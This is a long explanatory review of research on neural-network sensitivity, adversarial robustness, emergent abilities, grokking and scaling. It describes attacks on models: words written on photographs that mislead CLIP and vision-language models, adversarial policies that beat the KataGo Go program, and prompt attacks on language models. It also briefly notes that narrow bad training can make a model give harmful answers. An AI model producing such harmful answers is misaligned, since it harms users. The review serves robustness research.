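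Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Edge of chaos as a guiding principle for modern neural network training*, varied the strength of weight decay in a network with one hidden layer, where they could calculate the boundary between order and chaos from the weights alone. Without weight decay, the network moved from the ordered phase into chaos, and its test loss was lowest near the boundary. A decay strength of 0.00009 kept the network at the boundary and gave the highest test accuracy. Varying weight decay is closer to a causal test, but an intermediate strength usually works best, for reasons that need not involve chaos. It is also unclear why stability under repetition would matter, since a classifier in use processes each image only once.

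Feng and colleagues suggest in their discussion that models in the chaotic phase learn unstable features, and so neither generalise well nor resist perturbations. They measured generalisation on test images from the same source as the training images, but ran no adversarial attacks. If they are right, unstable features cause both failures, and moving a network to the edge of chaos would improve both generalisation and robustness, with no trade-off between them.

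But being near the edge of chaos cannot be enough to make a network robust. Feng and colleagues found that ordinary training brings accurate networks close to that edge, yet ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10 lose nearly all their accuracy under adversarial attack.

### Average growth and the worst direction

A network can damp almost every small difference and still be very easy to attack. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent directions, stretches one of them tenfold and multiplies the other 999 by 0.9. For a random difference, the squared distance changes on average by a factor of

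$$\frac{10^2+999\times0.9^2}{1000}\approx0.91,$$

which puts the layer in the ordered phase. An attacker who chooses the one sensitive direction still gets a tenfold increase. In a wide layer of independent random weights, no direction is stretched much more than about twice the average, so the average is a fair guide. Training can create much larger differences between directions.

Kent measured growth under deliberately chosen perturbations. The susceptibility ratio of a network $h$ for an input $x$ and a perturbation $\delta$ is

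$$\psi=\frac{|h(x)-h(x+\delta)|}{|\delta|},$$

where $\delta$ comes from five gradient steps that try to change the output as much as possible. Kent averaged the logarithm of $\psi$ over many images and perturbation sizes to get a ratio for the whole network.

In an 18-layer ResNet trained to recognise 101 kinds of food, a small difference in the input grew by a factor of about 747 by the output, or an exponent of 0.37 per layer. This factor changed little when the size of the perturbation varied by three orders of magnitude. A 152-layer ResNet had a factor only 8% higher, so its exponent per layer was about 0.04. When networks differ in depth, the exponent per layer is therefore a poor guide to the total growth, which is what matters to an attacker.

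Kent then built plain convolutional networks of different depths. The table gives the susceptibility ratios for those with 32 channels.

| Layers | Random weights, random inputs | Trained weights, food photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 579 |
| 8 | 2.8 | 2,144 |
| 32 | 109 | 3,163 |
| 64 | 96 | 2,046 |

With random weights, the ratio rose roughly exponentially with depth up to 32 layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained networks, the ratio was far higher and depended much less on depth. Even a trained network with two layers was more sensitive than a random one with 64. The inputs also differed between the two columns, so training may not account for the whole increase. Still, the growth of differences in random networks is a poor guide to how brittle trained networks will be.

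Networks with higher ratios had lower accuracy under attack, with a correlation of −0.91 at one attack size. The ratio is still an imperfect measure of robustness, because doubling all the output scores doubles the ratio but also doubles the gaps between the scores, so no answer changes. Kent allows for this by dividing the distance to the nearest decision boundary by the ratio, much as in the earlier Lipschitz calculation. The result only estimates how large a perturbation the network withstands, because the ratio is an average over images and the attack may miss the worst direction.

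Kent concludes that making networks deeper increases their vulnerability faster than their accuracy. The evidence is mixed, since the ratio fell between 32 and 64 layers, and Kent cites a study that found deeper networks more robust than wider ones.

### The layers of a language model

When the same matrix acts at every step, a difference gradually turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. Each layer of a language model has its own weights, so the next layer may stretch a different direction or shrink the one that the previous layer stretched.

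Farid measured this in two small language models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12, using checkpoints saved during training. In the smaller model, the average layer could at first stretch a difference by a factor of about 2, beyond the general growth of the activations. By the end of training, this factor was about 10. The larger model changed in nearly the same way.

The network as a whole ended up much less sensitive than these figures suggest. Calculated from Farid's exponents, the greatest possible stretch across all the layers rose from about 200 to about 1,000 in both models during training. If each layer's most sensitive direction had fed into the next layer's, the total for Pythia-70M would have been over 100 million. Training made the individual layers more sensitive but also made their sensitive directions less aligned.

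These results come from eight prompts of 16 tokens and two models that are tiny by current standards. Farid did not measure how the models respond to attacks or to unfamiliar text, and left open whether the alignment of layers predicts robustness.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, followed small random changes through the layers of a larger model, a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before answering. The changes grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last layers. A second model, Phi-4-mini with 3.8 billion parameters, gave similar results.

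They traced the growth to two parts of each layer that can amplify a difference: attention, which lets each token's representation draw on earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. Normalisation, which rescales the activations, limits the growth. Within a single pass, doubling a small initial change also doubled the change in the middle layers, with no sudden jumps. The measured exponent was 0.993, where exact proportionality would give 1.

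### When one token changes

Small differences can cause abrupt changes when a language model generates text. The model computes a score for every possible next token, chooses one, adds it to the text and runs again. If the two best tokens have scores of 5.00 and 4.99, a change of 0.02 in the difference between them can reverse the choice, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on a different token.

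Jaca and colleagues made tiny random changes to the numerical encoding of a prompt and always chose the highest-scoring token, so token selection involved no chance. At first, the original and altered runs produced identical text, and the difference between their internal states sometimes shrank, giving a negative exponent. When the runs eventually chose different tokens, their internal states diverged almost immediately. About 90% of pairs followed this pattern.

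An exponential curve fits such a jump badly, and Jaca and colleagues say that the Lyapunov exponent can't be estimated robustly because tokens are discrete. They propose counting the tokens until two runs first differ. This count is more useful in practice, but it doesn't establish that the model is strictly chaotic, because even a model that damps differences most of the time would produce the same jump if a near tie between tokens led to a different continuation.

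Limiting how far back attention could reach helped show how the disturbance spread. The runs never separated when each token could attend only to itself, but they separated almost immediately with very short windows. With intermediate windows they often stayed together, because the model generated enough identical tokens to push the altered prompt out of the window before any choice changed. With long windows the prompt stayed within reach and the runs did separate, though later. Attention therefore carries the disturbance forward, as expected, since no other part of the model passes information between tokens.

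Two solutions to a mathematics problem can use different words and reach the same answer, so divergent text does not necessarily mean brittle behaviour. Robustness requires the answer to stay right, which distances between texts or internal states do not measure. The experiments on generated text also used only one model and random changes, so they show how readily that model's wording changes, but not how easily an attacker could make it fail.

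Text generation can also fail by being too stable. Farid had GPT-2 and Pythia-160M continue 40 prompts, always choosing the highest-scoring token. On 37 of the prompts, each model fell into a loop, repeating a phrase or sentence. In GPT-2, the smallest gap within a cycle between the score of the loop's next token and that of its best competitor typically rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 3.63 in the twentieth, so the loop became harder to disturb.

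Developers usually add randomness by dividing the scores by a temperature $T$ before the model turns them into probabilities. A token whose score is $\Delta$ below the leading token's is then $e^{-\Delta/T}$ times as likely. At a temperature of 0.5, another token is about 49% as likely as the loop's token when the gap is 0.36, but only 0.07% as likely when the gap is 3.63.

When Farid sampled from GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.3, 68% of texts ended in a loop. At 0.9 none did, but even higher temperatures made the text incoherent. The range between loops and incoherence only loosely resembles an edge of chaos, because raising the temperature adds noise, whereas in a chaotic system small differences grow even without noise.

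### Does nonlinearity explain both?

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) claims more broadly that nonlinearity makes neural networks sensitive and is also necessary for them to learn complex patterns, as part of a larger attempt to explain why new abilities appear abruptly. If this is right, brittleness and wide-ranging ability would share one very general source.

Two linear layers with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$ compute $W_2(W_1x)=(W_2W_1)x$, which a single layer with weights $W_2W_1$ could also compute, so depth adds no new functions unless there is a nonlinear step between the layers.

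The evidence on sensitivity is weaker. Havlík relies mainly on Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one weight by about $10^{-10}$ before training can have the same effect as choosing all the starting weights afresh. This finding is about how sensitive training is to its starting weights, and two training runs that end with very different weights can still produce networks that are equally accurate and equally robust to altered inputs.

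Sensitivity to inputs does not require nonlinearity either. The linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues was brittle. Kent calculated how much random networks amplify small differences with and without a nonlinear step. A purely linear layer with $d$ neurons and weights of variance 1 multiplies small differences by about $\sqrt d$. Adding ReLU switches off about half of the neurons and lowers the factor to about $\sqrt{d/2}$. With 100 neurons, the factors are about 10 and 7, so the nonlinear step reduces the growth here.

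Havlík could reply that activations in the linear network grow just as fast, so a random difference does not become larger relative to them. Chaos in the strict sense requires nonlinearity, because something has to keep the states within bounds while they separate. But an adversarial perturbation only needs to push a score past a threshold, which it can do through a single linear map.

Some robust solutions also depend on nonlinearity. In the cluster problem of Frei and colleagues, the robust network relies on neurons that do not respond to small changes in the input. A linear classifier cannot ignore small changes while responding to large ones, because its response is always proportional to the change. Min and Vidal's more strongly nonlinear neurons also improved robustness.

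Nonlinearity is necessary for complex abilities, but it can either increase or reduce brittleness. It also cannot explain why one deep network is more robust than another, since adversarially trained networks use the same nonlinear steps as ordinary ones. It is therefore too general to be a useful shared cause. A useful explanation would have to specify which nonlinear functions training produces and why they are sensitive in directions that should not matter.

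### When the right answer is sensitive

A tiny change to the pixels in a photograph of a dog should not change a model's answer. But in some problems, such as predicting turbulent flow, a tiny change to the input does change the correct answer, and a model that ignores it is wrong. Two almost identical initial states of a fluid can develop into flows with completely different eddies.

Molinaro, Lanthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for fast and accurate statistical computation of fluids*, compared ways of predicting such flows with neural networks. They point out that an individual flow is very sensitive to its starting state, but statistics such as the average and spread of the speed at each point are much more stable. Engineers therefore often simulate flows from many slightly different starting states and study the distribution of outcomes, which takes a lot of computation.

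Networks trained to minimise squared error failed at this task. Suppose some starting states are too similar for the network to distinguish, and the velocity they lead to at some point is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Predicting +1 gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Predicting 0 always gives an error of 1, so training favours 0, although the velocity is never 0. In the experiments, these networks blurred away the small eddies and gave almost no spread of outcomes for nearly identical starting states. They were stable under small changes because they left out real variation.

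Molinaro and colleagues instead trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from examples of real flows. To generate a new flow, it starts from pure noise and removes it in stages, guided by the initial state of the fluid. Different noise gives different flows. On the Taylor–Green vortex, a standard turbulence problem, the model reproduced both the average and the spread, and its errors in the spread were about a tenth as large as the other networks' errors.

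The test data also differed from the training data. The model was trained on a wide range of starting states, with only one outcome for each. In the test, it had to predict the whole distribution of outcomes for states clustered tightly around a single one. The model generalised well because its individual predictions could vary as much as the real flows do, while the statistics remained stable.

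Whether sensitivity counts as brittleness therefore depends on how much the correct output changes when the input does. A low Lyapunov exponent or a small Lipschitz constant is desirable in a classifier near ordinary photographs, where small changes rarely alter the correct label, but it would be a mistake in a model that predicts individual turbulent flows, where small differences grow quickly.

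## Sudden new abilities, scale, and whether robustness comes with them

A model's behaviour can also change abruptly as it gets larger or trains for longer. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) give the example of a three-digit addition test on which a language model with 6 billion weights scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If robustness appears in the same way, brittle models might only need to be larger or train for longer. Whether that is plausible depends on what these jumps are and whether robustness has ever appeared this abruptly.

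### Two meanings of emergence

Wei and colleagues, who popularised the term for language models in 2022, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. ("Emergent misalignment", harmful behaviour that spreads from narrow training, is a different use of the word.)

Krakauer and colleagues prefer the older meaning of emergence from the study of complex systems, in which a system with many parts has a much simpler description that still predicts what it will do. This does not require a sudden change. Water, for example, consists of molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but an engineer can predict its flow from a few bulk quantities such as pressure and total mass. Adding the details of individual molecules would barely improve the prediction.

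A sudden jump in performance also doesn't show that an ability is emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. They point out that a computer program may fail completely until someone adds its last missing part. Its performance then jumps, but no simpler description of it has appeared. To show that a language model has an emergent ability in this sense, researchers would have to look inside it and find a few high-level variables that it uses to produce its answers. The network trained on Othello moves is a candidate because it forms an internal representation of the board, but its many narrow rules for particular squares make it less clear how simple that representation is.

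The two meanings of emergence have different implications for robustness. If a network's answer depended on the input only through a few high-level variables, a change that left those variables unchanged could not affect the answer. The same variables might also apply in unfamiliar situations, which is why Krakauer and colleagues connect emergence with generalisation. Emergence in their sense could therefore be a shared cause of OOD generalisation and robustness. It would not guarantee robustness, because an attacker could still target the step that computes the variables from pixels or words. A jump in a test score implies much less, and Krakauer and colleagues cite several abilities that researchers called emergent and later found to be narrow or fragile.

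### When steady progress looks abrupt

Some jumps come from how researchers score the answers. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed how this can happen. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with probability $q$. The model gets the whole task right with probability $q^{10}$. If $\ell$ is the model's loss on each step, then $q=e^{-\ell}$ and the probability of complete success is $e^{-10\ell}$. The table assumes each model is ten times the size of the one before and has half its loss.

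| Relative size | Loss per step | Probability of getting one step right | Average number of steps right | Probability of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 8.2 | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 9.0 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 9.5 | 60.7% |

The first increase in size adds more than two correct steps but raises the rate of complete success by less than two percentage points. The last increase adds half a correct step and raises that rate by 24 points. On a test of 100 problems, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, so it would seem to have no ability.

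Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the arithmetic of the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many tokens of each answer were wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that an earlier survey had marked as emergent were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores, which required either an exact match with the target text or the choice of the right option. They also created a jump in an image classifier's performance by giving it credit only when it recognised every digit in a set.

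They do not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and they acknowledge that the steps of a real answer are not independent. A strict score may also be the right one, because someone who needs a correct sum gains little from nine correct digits out of ten.

Robust accuracy scores each image as a pass or a fail. Suppose training steadily moves the nearest misclassified point away from an image, from 0.2 to 1.2 times the permitted distance. The image scores zero until that point passes the limit, and one afterwards. If this happens for many images at once, robust accuracy will jump even though the network improved steadily. Researchers can check for this by testing several attack sizes or by measuring the distance to the nearest error.

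### Same size, same data, different ability

Some sudden improvements still appear when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models' performance on two sets of multiple-choice questions during training. Accuracy, the probability given to the right option and the squared error of the probabilities all began to improve only after the model's general training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These measures describe the text a model writes, so they are weaker evidence about its abilities.

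Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides of the dispute. Studies of scale usually train one model of each size. Zhao and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others failing.

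The share of successful models rose fairly gradually with model size. But if that share goes from 40% to 60%, the most common result changes from failure to success. A researcher who trains one model of each size will therefore often see a jump, at a size that depends partly on luck. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The difference between models that can add longer numbers and models that cannot was therefore not an artefact of measuring accuracy.

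There was also a real threshold in depth. One-layer models were perfect on the lengths they had trained on but never learned to add longer numbers, however wide the models were. Successful models first appeared at three layers, but models had to be considerably larger before most of those at a given size succeeded.

The pattern also appeared in larger models. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5, an openly available language model, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, the runs of the version with 0.5 billion weights formed two clusters, one near 0% accuracy and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models near 0% had not learned to answer in the required format. All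 80 runs of the version with 1.5 billion weights did about as well as guessing or better. So at least part of this "ability" came from learning the answer format rather than from knowledge.

### A wrong rule that fits the training data

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues bears more directly on brittleness. They trained transformers to turn English statements into questions, such as "The dog will sleep" into "Will the dog sleep?" A network can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Every training pair fitted both rules. The two rules differ on a sentence such as "The dog that can bark will sleep", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?"

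Being first in the sentence is a spurious feature here, so a network that relies on it can fail when a harmless clause is inserted. In this case, learning the right rule, which is to find the main clause, makes the network robust to that change and also helps it generalise out of distribution to new sentence structures.

Whether a network learned that rule depended partly on its random seed. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of the other training sentences whose structure favoured the grammatical rule. When the share was 90%, networks with three layers scored around 70% on the unfamiliar sentences, so they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most networks scored 100% but some scored 0%. The larger networks were more consistent, even when they had learned the wrong rule.

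A company that trains one very large model gets only one result from such a distribution. An ordinary test set may not reveal which rule the model learned, because both rules give the same answers on familiar data. Zhao and colleagues did not test their networks on adversarial perturbations, so it is unclear whether those that learned the right grammatical rule would also resist them.

### What changes inside when an ability appears

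Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of sudden improvement during training. They used saved checkpoints of the Pythia language models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size. In one task, the model saw a string of digits followed by the beginning of the same string, and had to continue it. All the models with 160 million or 410 million weights learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned earlier on average.

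The probability of the right digit stayed very low and then rose sharply between two checkpoints. At the same time, attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to draw on, went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on a few tokens. One head attended to the previous token, and another to the token the model had to copy. Baherwani and colleagues then inserted the later attention patterns of 16 heads into the earlier checkpoint, leaving its weights unchanged. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint did poorly because it lacked these patterns. However, the tests used single prompts and simple skills.

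Baherwani and colleagues reproduced the effect in a task where they knew which tokens mattered. The input was 16 random bits, and each output bit had to show whether the sum of three particular input bits was odd or even. A model that attends to only two of the three bits still has a 50% chance of being right, because the third can reverse the answer, so partial progress does little to lower the loss. During training, the loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the model learned which bits determined one of the outputs. When they added the correct pattern to the attention scores, the model learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

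This explains how an ability can be absent for thousands of training steps and then appear quickly, without the change being an artefact of measurement. Robustness won't necessarily appear in the same way. Learning to copy helps a model predict text, but ordinary training includes no adversarial attacks, so there may be no comparable pressure to become robust.

### Grokking and late robustness

Some networks become more robust without being trained against attacks, if training continues for long enough. The evidence comes from work on grokking, in which a network starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The networks first got every training sum right but most test sums wrong, and got the test sums right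 only after many more training steps. Training keeps changing a network even after it has fitted the data, as the implicit bias of gradient descent would suggest.

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, asked whether something similar happens in networks that generalise without delay. They trained ordinary image classifiers for far longer than usual and attacked the test images throughout. An 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 started to resist projected gradient descent attacks after about 10,000 steps, when its accuracy on clean images had already stopped rising. After 200,000 steps, its robust accuracy was almost as high as its clean accuracy. Humayun and colleagues found this effect, which they call delayed robustness, in several image classifiers and in a small language model trained on Shakespeare, all without adversarial training.

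Their explanation is based on the boundaries where neurons in a ReLU network switch on or off. A neuron with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ switches where $w\cdot x+b=0$, and between these boundaries the whole network is a linear function of its input. To measure how many boundaries lie near an image, Humayun and colleagues passed a small set of points around it through the network and counted the neurons that were on for some points and off for others. They call this count the local complexity.

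In most of Humayun and colleagues' experiments, local complexity fell at the start of training, rose while the network fitted the training data, and then fell again. Robustness appeared during the second fall, when the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered where the network switches from one class to another. They do not know why this happens so late. More training data and wider and deeper networks made it happen earlier, while random labels that the network had to memorise delayed it.

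Having few boundaries between linear pieces near an image is not enough for robustness, because the linear classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues had none and was still brittle. The linear function around the image must also have a small slope relative to the gap between the class scores. This is consistent with Humayun and colleagues' pictures of their networks, in which the steepest pieces lay close to the boundary between classes.

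The attack may also have become weaker. After long training, a network can be so confident that the gradient of its loss is almost zero, and an attack that follows the gradient may then miss errors. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* by using AutoAttack, a standard set of four different attacks. They still found that robustness rose late in training, although several of their perturbations were very small.

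The result is also less general than the paper's title suggests. Delayed robustness did not appear, or appeared much later, when the networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input across a group of training examples. Humayun and colleagues argue that batch normalisation keeps the boundaries close to the training data. Because it is very common in image classifiers, this effect may help explain why ordinary classifiers in other studies have almost no robust accuracy.

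### Very large activations

Fahradyan and colleagues propose a cause for the movement of the boundaries. In many trained networks, a handful of activations are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Suppose a neuron adds 0.1 times one of these activations to the contributions of all the others, which range from −1 to 1. If the large activation is 100, the neuron's input is always between 9 and 11. A small change to the other activations cannot switch the neuron off. In general, the distance from an activation vector $x$ to a neuron's boundary is

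$$\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|},$$

and Fahradyan and colleagues proved that one sufficiently large activation keeps this distance above any chosen value for every neuron in a layer. The proof assumes that each neuron gives enough weight to the large activation and leaves out attention and normalisation.

To test the idea, they set the largest activations in three trained networks to zero. They then measured accuracy and the percentage of predictions, right or wrong, that stayed the same under attack.

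| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unchanged under attack, before | Unchanged under attack, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer | 71.9% | 59.4% | 39.8% | 21.9% |
| Small language model (Shakespeare) | 63.5% | 26.0% | 59.4% | 2.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 41.2% | 21.1% | 6.6% | 1.0% |

Removing the same number of randomly chosen activations had hardly any effect, so the large activations matter for stability. But they also matter for accuracy, and a damaged network may be unstable for other reasons. Stability fell proportionally more than accuracy in all three networks, which is some evidence against that explanation.

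In the Pythia models, robustness rose during training as the large activations grew, without the long delay that Humayun and colleagues saw in image classifiers. Fahradyan and colleagues suggest that robustness appeared sooner because the training set was much larger. But even before the intervention, Pythia-160M kept only 6.6% of its predictions under attack. The attack also changed the numerical encoding of the tokens instead of the words, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would respond to misleading text.

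Large activations might also be relevant to OOD generalisation. Fahradyan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Crabbé and colleagues, which found that large activations indicate robustness to shifts in the distribution of photographs. They could therefore be a shared cause, but testing this would require removing the activations and measuring both effects in the same network, which none of these studies did.

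### When longer training makes robustness worse

Adversarial training can show the opposite trend. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls as adversarial training continues, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This effect, called robust overfitting, occurred on several image datasets and with both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks. Stopping at the peak matched the gains from almost every improvement to adversarial training that other researchers had published by then.

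The two findings can both be right because they concern different kinds of training. Ordinary training starts with almost no robustness, and long training can add some by simplifying the function around each image. Adversarial training produces robustness early, and a large network can then memorise how to handle perturbations of its training images, which would lower the loss on those images without helping on new ones. Yang and colleagues measured a similar gap in robust accuracy between training and test images.

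Longer training therefore does not reliably improve robustness. Its effect depends on the training objective, the amount of data and details such as batch normalisation. More data should reduce robust overfitting in particular, because a network trained on each image only once cannot memorise it through repetition.

### How far scale takes image classifiers

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured what more data, larger networks and more computation add to adversarial training. They used generative models to produce up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights, mostly showing each image once. They then fitted the loss with the formula

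$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and endless data. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the artificial images are.

Scale improved robustness, but slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose the size of the network and the dataset, then trained a classifier on 300 million images. It reached 74% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, three points above the previous record. The fitted curve levels off at about 90%, and they estimate that reaching human performance this way would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Their best model used a little over $10^{21}$, so the remaining 16 points would need roughly a billion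 times as much computation. The most robust network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison was only about one point better than theirs.

The forecast goes far beyond the experiments and assumes current methods. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that progress needs more efficient training and better architectures. Clean accuracy on the same images is close to 100%, so scale has raised it much further than robustness.

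Some of the remaining gap may come from attacks that change what an image shows. For example, a horse might now look more like another animal. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the images that had fooled their best network, and estimate that about 10% of attacked images no longer match their labels, so people would also score about 90%. These changes are not adversarial perturbations as defined here, because they alter the true answer, and no classifier should be expected to resist them. The study was small, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

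This complicates Yang and colleagues' argument, based on distances between real images, that a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists for CIFAR-10. An attacked image can lie where no real photograph does, and the photograph nearest to it in pixel distance may not match what a person sees in it. Their classifier could therefore get a perfect score on the test while keeping the original label in cases where people would change it.

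### Language models and Go programs

Language models show a similar difference between ability and robustness. *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models of different sizes under attacks that changed the text of the prompt. Without a specific defence, larger models were not consistently more robust, but they gained more from adversarial training than smaller models did. Size seems to make robustness easier to learn, much as having enough parameters to meet Bubeck and Sellke's bound makes smooth fitting possible without guaranteeing it.

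Programs that play the board game Go are a clearer case, because their ability is beyond doubt. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program stronger than any human player. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by steering them into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged badly. Human amateurs could easily beat the opponent itself. People who studied its method could beat KataGo and other strong programs without help from a computer.

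This was a failure of OOD generalisation that an opponent deliberately caused. It was not an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense, because the moves changed the position on the board and therefore the right reply. KataGo had learned from an enormous number of games against itself, but strong players rarely reach such positions, so the mistake did it little harm in training.

KataGo's developers and the researchers then tried to fix the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on examples of the unusual positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents could still beat every defended program.

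Ability and robustness mostly improve separately. They improve together when the same rule produces both, as in the networks that learned to find the main clause, or when training includes the relevant disturbance. Making a model larger doesn't guarantee either condition. However, these studies give little reason to think that scale itself reduces robustness. A larger model usually has more capacity to become robust, but whether it does depends on how developers train it.

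## When broad generalisation is itself the failure

The networks that learned to find the main clause became more reliable because one rule worked for many sentences. But when a rule does not suit the task, or the training examples are bad, broad generalisation spreads the error. CLIP can misclassify an object because of a word written on it, and a language model can start giving harmful answers to all kinds of questions after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

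### One unit for a picture and a word

CLIP learns by matching images to their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied what individual units in its last layers respond to. One unit responded to photographs of spiders, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man and images of the word "spider". Goh, Olah and colleagues compared it to neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular actor's photograph, drawing and written name. For contrast, they showed a unit in an older image classifier that detected photographed faces but hardly responded to drawings or text.

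Training on captions probably encourages units that respond to the same concept in different forms. A caption about spiders may belong to a photograph, a cartoon or a book cover with the word on it, and a unit that responds to all three helps CLIP match each image to its caption. OpenAI, which developed CLIP, considers this abstraction a simple explanation of the model's versatility, including its good results on sketches and cartoons.

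The same units make CLIP easy to mislead. One of them responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". If its output is roughly the sum of the evidence from shapes and the evidence from text, later steps receive only the total and can't separate the two. Writing "$$$" across a photograph of a dog therefore affects this unit much as adding a piggy bank would. Other units still respond to the dog, so CLIP mislabels the photograph only if the effect of the text outweighs theirs.

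Goh and colleagues measured how often text written on a photograph changes CLIP's classification. They put a short text at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs, which changed 7% to 8% of the pixels. The word "trash" made CLIP classify 95.4% of the photographs as "waste container", and "shark" made it classify 62.2% as "great white shark". "Meow" produced "Siamese cat" for 46.5%, and "$$$" produced "piggy bank" for 36.4%. Since "meow" is not the name of a cat breed, the attack must work through the text's meaning and not only by matching the spelling of a label. Handwritten labels on household objects also often changed CLIP's classification.

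Goh and colleagues found several of these attacks by looking for units that respond to particular text, which supports the idea that the units cause the errors. Removing the units and measuring both the errors and CLIP's accuracy on drawings would be a stronger test of whether the same units cause both.

The attack doesn't change the true answer, but it is plainly visible, so it is not a small change in the $\ell_\infty$ sense. The written word is better described as a spurious feature, like the water behind a water bird, because it often predicts the caption in training. The error also differs from interference. The word and the picture share a unit because their meanings are related, so giving the network more dimensions would not necessarily separate them.

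### Separating reading from recognition

Newer models still make this mistake. Vision-language models answer questions about images, and many use CLIP to process the image. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 such models by 26% on average.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for where in CLIP text in an image takes effect. They pasted wrong class names onto photographs and trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the word from each layer's activations. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word was low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half and passed 99% at the last layer. The sharp rise came after layers with a few attention heads that concentrate on the parts of an image containing text.

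Hufe and colleagues then stopped a small set of these heads from adding to the vector that CLIP compares with captions. This set was 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and no more than about a tenth of the heads in any model. In one of the larger models, accuracy on photographs with wrong words rose from 46.7% to 68.8%, while accuracy on unaltered photographs fell only from 83.2% to 82.6%. So the network processes the picture and the word along partly separate routes, although both may activate the same concept in the end. Hufe and colleagues studied transformers, so this may not hold for the units that Goh and colleagues found in a convolutional version of CLIP.

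The altered models are worse at recognising text, and their accuracy on a word-recognition test fell by 8 to 30 percentage points. This trade-off is worthwhile where reading is not needed. For example, misleading text lowered the accuracy of a skin-cancer classifier built on CLIP from 84.1% to 62.1% on one set of images, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4%.

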